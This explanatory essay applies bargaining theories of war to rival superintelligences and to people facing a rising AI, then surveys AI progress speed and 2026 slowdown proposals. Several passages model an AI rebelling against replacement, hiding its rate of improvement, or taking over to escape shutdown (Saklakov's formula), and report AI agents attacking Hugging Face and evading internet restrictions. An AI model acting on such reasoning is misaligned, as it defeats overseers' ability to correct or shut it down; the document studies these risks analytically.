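An agent that is falling behind may attack first if it is still strong enough to fight and can foresee that it will be weaker later. This is called preventive war, and it can happen even when neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off, as in the earlier example of A and B. One reason is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it is stronger. The declining side might be content with today's division if it would last. But the rising side will be able to demand more later, and the declining side will have to give way because fighting from a weaker position would be even worse. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the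 peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

German leaders had this fear in 1914, when Russia's military power was growing quickly. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He thinks this made Germany much more willing to risk a war, but didn't cause the war on its own.

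### How large a shift an agreement can survive

Suppose two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, for ever. The declining side would win a war with probability q now and q′ from the next period on. It values each period at d times the one before, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − d). The winner of a war takes the whole stream, and fighting costs the declining side a share c of the stream's value. War now is therefore worth

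(q − c) / (1 − d)

If the declining side keeps the peace, the most it can get today is everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rising side will leave it just enough to stop it from fighting. War is therefore the better choice when

(q − c) / (1 − d) > 1 + d · (q′ − c) / (1 − d)

Multiplying by 1 − d and collecting the terms gives

q − d · q′ > (1 − d)(1 + c)

Fearon's own formula is equivalent, although he counts the cost of war as a single sum instead of a share of the stream.

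For example, with invented values of 0.9 for d and 0.1 for c, the right-hand side is 0.11. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in one period, the left-hand side is 0.33. The declining side attacks because war is worth 5 to it, while peace is worth only 2.8 even if it is offered everything today. If the same total fall is spread over six periods, at 0.05 per period, the left-hand side never exceeds 0.105 and peace can hold.

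Peace still costs the rising side a great deal in the slow case:

| Declining side's chance of winning | Share of this period's benefit that prevents an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95% |
| 0.55 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 85% |
| 0.45 | 80% |
| 0.40 | 75% |
| 0.35 | 70% |
| 0.30, from then on | 20% |

When power shifts gradually, the rising side never has to make a promise about the distant future, because each concession makes up for the declining side's loss of strength in one period. When the whole loss comes at once, one period's benefit is too small to make up for it, and war follows. If the rising side also loses 0.1 by fighting, both sides would do better under any permanent split that gives the declining side between 50 and 70 per cent, but nobody can make the split permanent.

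### Who keeps what peace saves

The formula assumes that the rising side will later take everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, also considers the case where the declining side makes the offers and keeps the savings. If each side loses 0.1 from the fighting itself, the limit rises from 0.11 to 0.29. The sudden fall to 0.3 still leads to war, but the declining side could now accept the same fall in two steps of 0.15.

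This difference affects how much making war more destructive helps to keep the peace. Under the first assumption, tripling the declining side's cost to 0.3 raises the limit only to 0.13, because the rising side can exploit the declining side's greater reluctance to fight. Under the second, doubling both sides' costs to 0.2 raises the limit to 0.48, and even the sudden fall no longer leads to war. More destructive weapons, or profitable trade that a war would interrupt, therefore do much more for peace if the declining side can count on a share of what peace saves.

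Patience also matters, since a superintelligence might care about the far future almost as much as about today. Under the first assumption, with d = 0.9 and a 60 per cent chance of winning, the declining side can accept a fall of about 5.6 percentage points in one period. At d = 0.99, it can accept only about half a point, because one period's benefit is a much smaller part of what a patient agent stands to lose. If the patient agent kept the savings from peace, it could accept a sudden fall of about 20 points.

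Powell's general rule covers both cases. Bargaining fails when the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could get by fighting.

### Rival superintelligences

Suppose two superintelligences are equally capable, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. If the first doubles its capability in a single period and the second does not improve, the second's chance of winning falls from 50 to 33 per cent. With d and c as before, the left-hand side of the formula is 0.2, so whether there is a war depends on who would keep the savings from peace. If the first instead becomes eight times as capable, the left-hand side is 0.4 and the second attacks regardless of who would keep the savings.

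Two agents can face the same problem even if neither is growing more powerful. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose either superintelligence would win 80 per cent of the time by striking first, and the damage each suffers from war is equivalent to 10 per cent of the benefits in dispute. Each would need at least 70 per cent of the benefits to forgo a surprise attack, or 140 per cent between them. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because an agent that trusts the other may not survive. Powell points out that this is also a sudden shift in power, since an agent that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

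Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. Even in 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about it, they had already lived in peace with the same weapons. That is less reassuring about superintelligences, whose weapons might change from month to month.

Agents can also bargain over something that makes its holder stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and a war followed. Computing power could pose the same problem, because an agent that gained some in a settlement could use it to press for more.

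However, Powell reports Fearon's later proof that a series of concessions can avoid war if small concessions cause only small changes in strength. This result can fail when a concession causes a sudden jump in strength, as when an army gains a mountain pass that is worth more to it than all the land around it. Handing over chips a few at a time might therefore be safe where handing over control of a whole data centre would not be.

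Constant deterrence can also become too expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In Powell's model of very patient rivals, at least one prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on arms. If they spent 20 per cent on arms and a war would destroy 10 per cent, at least one would attack even though the balance of power was steady. This is a problem for the view that superintelligences could deter one another for ever, particularly if they could fight without destroying much.

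Agents that could bind themselves with code that others can read would avoid many of these difficulties. But a commitment can also prevent a bargain, and *Freeing Thucydides* mentions the possibility that a country has already used the same technology to commit itself to making no deals.

### People facing an AI that is gaining on them

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AI with broadly human abilities. He expects commitment problems to be especially likely between AIs and people because AI capabilities may increase in sudden jumps. The two sides may also lack obvious focal points, such as a border or a customary limit on weapons, that would help them coordinate to keep a conflict small.

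If people have a 90 per cent chance of defeating an AI this year and a 50 per cent chance next year, the left-hand side of the formula is 0.45, well above either limit. People would do better to shut the AI down now, even if it sincerely promised to treat them well, unless they could hold it to the promise. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide how fast it was improving.

The AI can also be the declining side. Suppose its makers plan to replace it next period with a successor that has different goals, and it will have no chance of winning after that. The most they can credibly offer it is everything today and nothing afterwards. With the same d and c, the AI does better to fight if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent, so it might rebel even though it would probably lose. Its makers could promise to preserve a copy or keep serving some of its goals, but the AI would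 have to rely on that promise after it had lost the power to object.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would do better to take control than to leave people in charge. The AI receives a reward of 1 in each step while it is running. In each step people shut it down with probability p, and after that it receives nothing. It can instead take over at an immediate cost C, which uses up one step's reward but ends the risk of shutdown. If γ is the weight it puts on the next step, like d above, it gains by taking over when

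C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each step, a takeover is worth 99 before subtracting the penalty for taking over, and cooperation is worth 50.25. So the AI takes over if the penalty is below 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, the limit is only about 3.7. With γ at 0.5, the AI wouldn't take over even with no penalty, because it cares too little about the future.

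Saklakov then considers people who know the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, people do best to shut it down first, so no peaceful arrangement is stable. If it would lose something, peace is possible, although each side might still attack because it expects the other to. He concludes that people must make the AI prefer not to fight, through alignment or strong outside controls. The part about alignment is nearly true by definition, since he represents an aligned AI as one that would lose an enormous amount by taking over.

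The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the AI in the first example would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. Saklakov's model therefore fits better if the AI is already much stronger than people, and less well if it is still catching up.

The result also depends heavily on p. If people could bind themselves never to shut the AI down, cooperation would be worth 100, and the AI would do worse by taking over even if the takeover itself didn't reduce its payoff. If a takeover reduced its payoff by 10, the AI would still do better by cooperating as long as the risk of shutdown stayed below about one in 800 per step. But people have good reason to keep the ability to shut down an AI whose goals they don't trust. Because neither side can promise restraint, the AI has a motive to attack and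 people have a motive to shut it down.

### Rights as a basis for peace

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* presents the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which people and an AI both attack, although both would prefer peace. Its proposed remedy is to give AIs the property and contract rights mentioned earlier, plus the right to sue people who harm them. Trade would then give each side something to lose by attacking. Because the trade would consist of many small deals, neither side would have to risk everything on the other's good faith.

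In Saklakov's first example, if the AI would lose nothing by taking over, trade would have to make each step under human law worth about twice as much to the AI as a step on its own to keep the peace. The law could also help by making arbitrary shutdown less likely. These effects would combine, and peace would be easier still to keep if the AI stood to lose something in a takeover.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is less secure when power is shifting. An AI that owns property can buy computers, which may make it stronger faster and give people more reason to act early. Once it no longer needs anything people sell, it may also lose its reason to respect their property. Their basic model has only one round, so it can't represent this change. The proposal is most convincing while both sides need each other and neither expects the other to become much stronger soon. It would last longer if courts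 could still enforce people's claims after the AI became the stronger party, but someone would have to be strong enough to enforce the courts' decisions. Any other agreement that people negotiated while they still had bargaining power would have the same problem.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States may face a commitment problem before any superintelligence exists. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build one and finds a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds. A state that expects its rival to become unbeatable next year has much the same reason to attack as the declining side in the formula.

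In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage is a preventive attack, but a successful cyberattack on a training run would be much less destructive than a war. If the sabotage kept a state's chance of winning a war at 60 per cent instead of letting it fall to 30, that state would not need to start one.

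The threat has to reach the rival in time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which a state's secret project is discovered, but the state calms its rivals with token concessions while it continues the work. The rivals underestimate the danger and the project succeeds. A similar delay occurred with the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where foreign inspections came two years after a defector disclosed it. An AI project might need only a few months.

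A very large prize also makes deterrence harder. Suppose a state values success at 100, would lose 10 if its rivals sabotaged the project, and would get 0 if it held back. It will go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above about 91 per cent. The threat would be stronger if sabotage could lead to a nuclear war, but then the state making it might be reluctant to carry it out.

Sabotage might also be possible only for a limited time. If the leading state is moving its computers underground, or its AI is quickly getting better at cyberdefence, rivals have to carry out their threat soon or lose the ability to. Deterrence could then cause the early attack it was meant to prevent. Deterrence would be most stable if data centres stayed vulnerable, states could observe one another's progress well, and AI advanced in small steps.

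In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, these threats hold until the leading states agree on a treaty that superintelligences enforce. In another, a state caught with a secret project gives up its advantage and joins an international project. Both endings are possible, but they require the states to replace the threats with something more permanent.

### Where the simple model may be wrong

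The formula assumes that both sides know the chances of winning, but they may disagree about those chances or exaggerate their strength. According to *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if one side has private information about the balance of power. Goldstein expects such problems to be especially severe between people and AIs because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. He recommends better measurement, which should prevent some wars that would otherwise start by mistake.

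Better information would not prevent a war that both sides already understood perfectly. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that it could not accept them. An accurate test showing that an AI was about to overtake everyone else could likewise make the others more willing to fight.

The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. In Powell's account, a faction may choose a war that is bad for its country because victory would help it stay in power. In the earlier example, A has a 70 per cent chance of beating B, war would destroy a fifth of the stock, and any split giving A between 56 and 76 per cent is better for both sides than war. Suppose the faction ruling A would keep power with probability 0.9 after a victory but only 0.5 after a settlement, and whichever faction rules gets 80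 per cent of A's share while the other gets the rest. The ruling faction would then demand at least about 83 per cent for A, more than the 76 per cent B would concede. A company's managers or a government's ministers could face such a choice over an AI project, even if the AI had no internal divisions.

The assumption that nobody can slow the shift matters most. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large, rapid shifts in economic history "exceedingly rare". The United States also let its nuclear monopoly end without starting a preventive war. In *The Argument for Near Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer objects that bargaining models rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs, even between parties with different goals and unequal strength. That is a fair objection to the claim that misalignment alone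 leads to conflict with AI, but it is weaker against Fearon's argument, which concerns how fast relative strength changes.

A rising side that knows its growth will provoke an attack may choose to grow more slowly. For this reason, Fearon notes, states in the old European balance of power sometimes let others make compensating gains. In the illustration, the sudden shift provokes a war worth 3 to the rising side, while the same shift spread over six periods allows a peace worth 5. The rising side would therefore gain by accepting a limit on its growth, such as the cap on improvements in AI capabilities that Goldstein suggests, or a broader proposal to slow AI development.

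But if it could make the whole jump without anyone noticing, it would get more than 7. That temptation makes inspection essential to any such limit. Rivals who suspect a secret jump may also attack a state that has kept its word. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes Debs and Monteiro's argument that uncertainty can cause preventive war whether or not the other side is trying to shift the balance. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme.

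## Whether people and institutions could keep up

Slower growth might calm a rival, and it would also give people more time to understand events and decide what to do. Even if superintelligences kept every promise to one another and wished people well, people might still lose their say in events because those events moved too fast.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard to defend his forest against an army that is cutting it down. Amodei writes that rousing him is nearly impossible because he takes a full day just to say hello to another tree.

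### What speed alone can do

If AI capability doubles every four months and a law takes two years to draft and pass, capability will double six times before the law takes effect. AI will then be 64 times as capable as when drafting began, on whatever measure is doubling. Some laws can still work after such a change. A ban on fraud, for example, can work much the same whatever tools the fraudster has. But Lawfare, a website on law and national security, criticises many American bills for treating AI as a static, uniform technology, and warns that their definitions may not cover future models.

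People can make some decisions in days, but even that may be too slow. For an agent that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a week of human deliberation is equivalent to nearly two years. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and such an agent could do as much thinking in about three hours as a person could in that time. Two agents might get into a dispute, threaten each other and reach a settlement while heads of government were asleep. A well-meaning agent could choose to wait for people, but waiting would do little good if the other agent had already acted.

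People also need time to learn new work. If AI takes over 2 per cent of occupations each year, someone who starts a three-year course to enter a new occupation has a 94 per cent chance that it will still exist when they finish. If AI takes over 30 per cent a year, the chance falls to 34 per cent, and an occupation that does survive the course will last on average less than three more years. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how retraining could stop making sense even while the economy grew quickly. People would then depend on whoever distributed the new wealth.

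Institutions learn largely by making mistakes and correcting them. If it takes a year to see that a rule has failed and another year to replace it, an institution gets 50 attempts in a century but only five in a decade. Some mistakes can't be corrected, such as giving control of an army to an AI that nobody can later remove.

### The twentieth century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse argue that a century of technological progress could come in about a decade. They ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935.

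In this history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows about 200 days later. The Second World War begins and ends within about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions in one year. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

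If technological change sped up tenfold and people thought and acted ten times as fast too, the same events would happen sooner. The difficulty comes from whatever stays slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining that technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The comparison works better for inventions than for politics. Faster research would bring the bomb sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily make diplomatic crises ten times as frequent, since technology plays little part in causing many of them. But even one crisis over a new weapon would be harder to handle if nobody had had time to learn what the weapon could do.

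### Where the century comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from global research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that each year companies multiply the computing power available for running AI by about 2.5, and better methods let the same computing power do about ten times as much work. Together, these would multiply the number of AIs doing research by about 25 every year. AI makes little difference to total effort while its share is small, but once it contributes as much as people do, the total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate.

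More effort doesn't produce progress in proportion. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A standard equation that includes both effects is

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^φ

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and k is a constant. A value of λ below 1 represents duplication, and a value of φ below 1 represents the growing difficulty of discovery. It is Sandberg's growth equation with research effort added.

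Using a model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. A rough calculation shows why. If effort grew by 4 per cent a year, it would reach about 50 times its present level after a century. Making that century's last discoveries ten times as fast would take at least ten times as much effort, or about 500 times the present level. Duplicated work raises the figure further.

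They then estimate how much research effort AI would supply in the decade after it matched human researchers. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing because there isn't enough electricity, and better AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which they think would be enough for more than 300 years of progress at current rates. The argument therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

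The apparently enormous margin depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand, but that allowance is a guess. If an experiment takes a year and nothing can replace it, ten million more researchers won't produce the result any sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI can do nearly all the mental work of research, and they expect that to happen within two decades.

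### What people could leave to later AI

People might not need to prepare for most of this. If the first superintelligence is badly misaligned, other preparations may not matter, and if it is well aligned, it could solve the remaining problems better than people can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, such as finding new drugs, where there is little point in spending heavily on a search by hand if AI will soon search much faster. They also think most work on advanced nanotechnology, and on technology for changing people's preferences, can wait.

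Other problems would arise before AI could help with them. A small group might use AI well below superintelligence to seize control of a government. The group would then control any later superintelligence, so others couldn't use it to restore the old balance of power. Persuasive AI could also damage public debate before anyone had built AI that could help repair it.

Some opportunities to act also pass early. Governments are now setting the rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules may affect how many drones they build later. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians in office when superintelligence arrives may have been elected years before. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it matters a great deal who holds power at the start.

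The United States and China could also agree that whichever of them gets superintelligence first will leave the other 20 per cent of the resources. This option exists only while nobody knows who will win. If a state's utility is the square root of its share, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth 0.45 to it, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. The deal should therefore appeal to both sides, but the winner might not keep its promise, so the two governments would need a way to bind themselves before the race was over.

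People could also put off a problem until they had better help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time, so that people could use superintelligent advice to decide how to divide what lies there. The agreement would work only if someone could stop the first launch.

AI could also help people keep up by checking arguments, forecasting the results of a policy or negotiating on a government's behalf. An AI negotiator might study both sides' secrets, propose a deal and then forget everything except the deal. This would help with disputes that start because neither side dares to reveal its strength. But somebody still has to read the advice and trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants working on sensitive matters often can't use the best AI models, and that politicians already choose many of their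 advisers for loyalty.

### How fast AI is changing, and how fast people are using it

The four-month doubling time comes from measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long they take skilled people. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

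The doubling time depends on the period measured. In the same table it was 89 days for models since 2024, but between six and seven months for the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. If a law took two years to pass, AI would meanwhile double in capability about eight times at the fastest of these rates, becoming about 300 times as capable by this measure, and between three and four times at the slowest, becoming about 12 times as capable.

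The latest readings are less reliable because METR is running out of long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that the current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March had already lowered recent values by up to a fifth, but that equals less than six weeks of progress at this speed. A more serious limit is that these are mostly well-defined software tasks, so a model that succeeds half the time on a 16-hour programming task may be of little use for running a hospital.

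Epoch AI's index looks much steadier. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's September 2026 update. This is consistent with METR's exponential growth, because a fixed number of points may represent a fixed multiple of task length, but it shows no sign of a sharp acceleration. METR's later finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace depended partly on unreleased models, which an index of public models would miss.

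Most companies are changing much more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, AI would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms. AI capability would double 14 times in that period if it kept doubling every four months. New technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so firms will probably adopt AI sooner than this estimate suggests. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of large firms were using AI agents widely, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

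Slow adoption gives workers and customers time to adapt. It is less reassuring about rivalry between superintelligences, because a few agents with their own computers wouldn't have to wait for ordinary firms. Slow adoption could also make later change more abrupt if firms that had ignored AI for years all adopted it once a competitor showed that it worked.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it came into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has delayed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

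The wait from August 2024 to December 2027 is 40 months. At the four-month rate, that is ten doublings, or growth by a factor of about a thousand. The 16-month postponement alone spans four doublings. Governments can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 many closed schools and borders within days, but they already had the legal powers and the danger was obvious. Parliaments could likewise prepare for AI by passing rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a certain level. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on such a trigger now, for example the point at which AI does half the work of AI researchers.

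### Whether physical limits would give people time

Max More argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would mostly have to work at the pace of its human partners. Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski develop a similar idea in *The Eternal Complement* (2026), an essay on an OpenAI website that publishes contributors' personal views. They argue that good ideas and the ability to carry them out are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories, factories and power stations can use them, progress will depend on how much people and machines can build and test.

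They give the example of astronomy, where Galileo needed two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost 10 billion dollars and involved more than 300 organisations in 14 countries. They also cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

If a fifth of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and nothing can shorten the wait, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times as fast. To get a century of progress in a decade, researchers would have to cut the wait to less than a tenth of the project's original length.

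MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could greatly reduce the delay from experiments. It could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the most useful experiments, run many at once, learn more from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that not every field has to speed up, because mathematics, computer science and parts of biology could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics did not advance.

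With this last point, they concede part of their argument. The strain depends on which fields speed up. A century of progress in pure mathematics, for example, wouldn't put most people out of work or force a president to decide in 20 minutes. Asirvatham and Mokski leave open the possibility that better reasoning could let a civilisation learn much more from far fewer experiments. Software needs few physical experiments, so cyberattacks, propaganda and financial trading might change very quickly while new power stations still took years to build. Institutions would then have plenty of time to adapt to some changes and almost none for others.

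Human institutions also differ from physical bottlenecks because a competitor can choose to do without them. Imagine two companies whose AIs can each plan a project in a day. One has a committee that takes six days to check each plan, and the other acts immediately. The second company finishes seven times as many plans. Even if one unchecked plan in a hundred fails badly, the second company may look better for months, and the first will be under pressure to weaken its checks.

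MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such races to the bottom between countries as well as companies. This is the selection argument applied to oversight. The argument fails if customers, courts or insurers punish bad plans quickly enough, but they might be too slow. So physical limits could give people time, but institutional limits would do so only if all the serious competitors had to observe them.

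### Slowing down on purpose

By the summer of 2026, people usually called a deliberate slowdown "pacing the frontier", after a public letter of that title. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry in August to a Formula 1 race behind a safety car, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

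Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one view of what people would use the time for, including much better methods for understanding what happens inside AI models, experienced independent auditors, stronger means of control and more research on automating alignment work.

Amodei took up the idea of a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares learning about dangerous AI from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers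 across the internet. He thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which also matters for the other two because no company can safely slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have. Amodei also wants voluntary standards while legislation is under way because, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly".

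Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would also accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk supported Amodei too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. This delay would give the public more time to adapt, but it would do little to slow a race between the companies, and outsiders would know less about who was ahead.

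OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused other work on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

President Trump refused to support a slowdown. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Romero also reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump and several AI companies did sign a voluntary accord at the end of September that encouraged outside checks, but it sets no limit on speed. The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting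 AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but wouldn't delay one.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives or worry about the effects. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that some fear a slowdown among the largest developers would consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up. The effect would depend on the rules. A limit that applied only to the leaders would let smaller companies catch up, while a costly approval process for everyone would protect the leaders.

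On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes a law that would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Amodei proposes waits of 60 to 90 days.

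The effect of such a wait depends on how much work stops. In the simplest case, each generation of models takes four months, doubles capability, and can't begin until the wait is over:

| Wait before each generation | Generations in two years | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 64 times |
| 14 days | 5.4 | about 40 times |
| 60 days | 4 | 16 times |
| 90 days | 3.4 | about 11 times |

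A company that waited 60 days while its rival didn't wait would be a quarter as capable after two years. In practice the gap would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. The table still shows why Amodei wants a law instead of a promise by one company. An account published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes a report that reaches the same conclusion about a pause. A laboratory that stops alone falls behind and achieves little, so the report proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together and check on one another.

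Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company is moving well over a hundred employees to safety and related work, and that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue. The six-week delay is only about a third of one doubling time.

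OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, makes a different proposal. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could change over time, and developers would need suitable safeguards before passing each threshold. This addresses the gap between people and machines more directly than a waiting period does. An agent allowed to think only twice as fast as people would wait just two weeks, in its own time, for a week of human deliberation. But the limits would be hard to enforce on anyone who wanted an advantage, and a developer that secretly exceeded them might become the strongest party in the world.

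The usual objection in the United States to slowing AI development is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies halved their pace for a year and Chinese companies did not slow down, nearly all of the present lead would disappear. ChinaTalk thinks this is too pessimistic because Chinese companies would have fewer new models and methods to learn from, and they are short of chips. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that releasing models later might even widen it. The estimate is least certain if a Chinese company's AI could do its own research, which is the case that matters most here,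 because that company would have much less need to follow anyone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest slowing the fastest period by beginning it earlier. If developers made easy improvements to algorithms now, fewer would remain for AI to find all at once later, and people would have longer to benefit from good advice. This conflicts with Amodei's plan to gain time before AI becomes dangerous. Beginning earlier makes sense only if people would use the extra years of moderately capable AI well, and it becomes less useful once AI has begun to speed up its own development.

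Capability would have to double every two years, instead of every four months, to double only once in the two years a law takes. The 90-day wait in the table would lengthen the doubling time only to about seven months. The July 2026 proposal to spread a year's development over a decade would slow the doubling more than enough, but no government had adopted it by early December.

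## How present AI agents behave towards one another

Nobody can yet watch superintelligences compete or make agreements, but AI agents already deal with one another in games, simulated crises and real computer networks. These agents are much weaker than superintelligences and most of the experiments are small, but the experiments can still show whether the behaviour that the four views predict appears at all, and under what conditions.

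*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways groups of AI agents can fail by what the agents want and what people want from them. Agents with the same goal can fail to cooperate (miscoordination), as can agents with different goals (conflict). Agents can also cooperate where people want them to compete (collusion), as when two shops' pricing programs keep prices high. Alignment alone wouldn't prevent all of these failures, because two agents that each serve their owners faithfully can still fight if the owners' interests clash.

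### Conflict in repeated games

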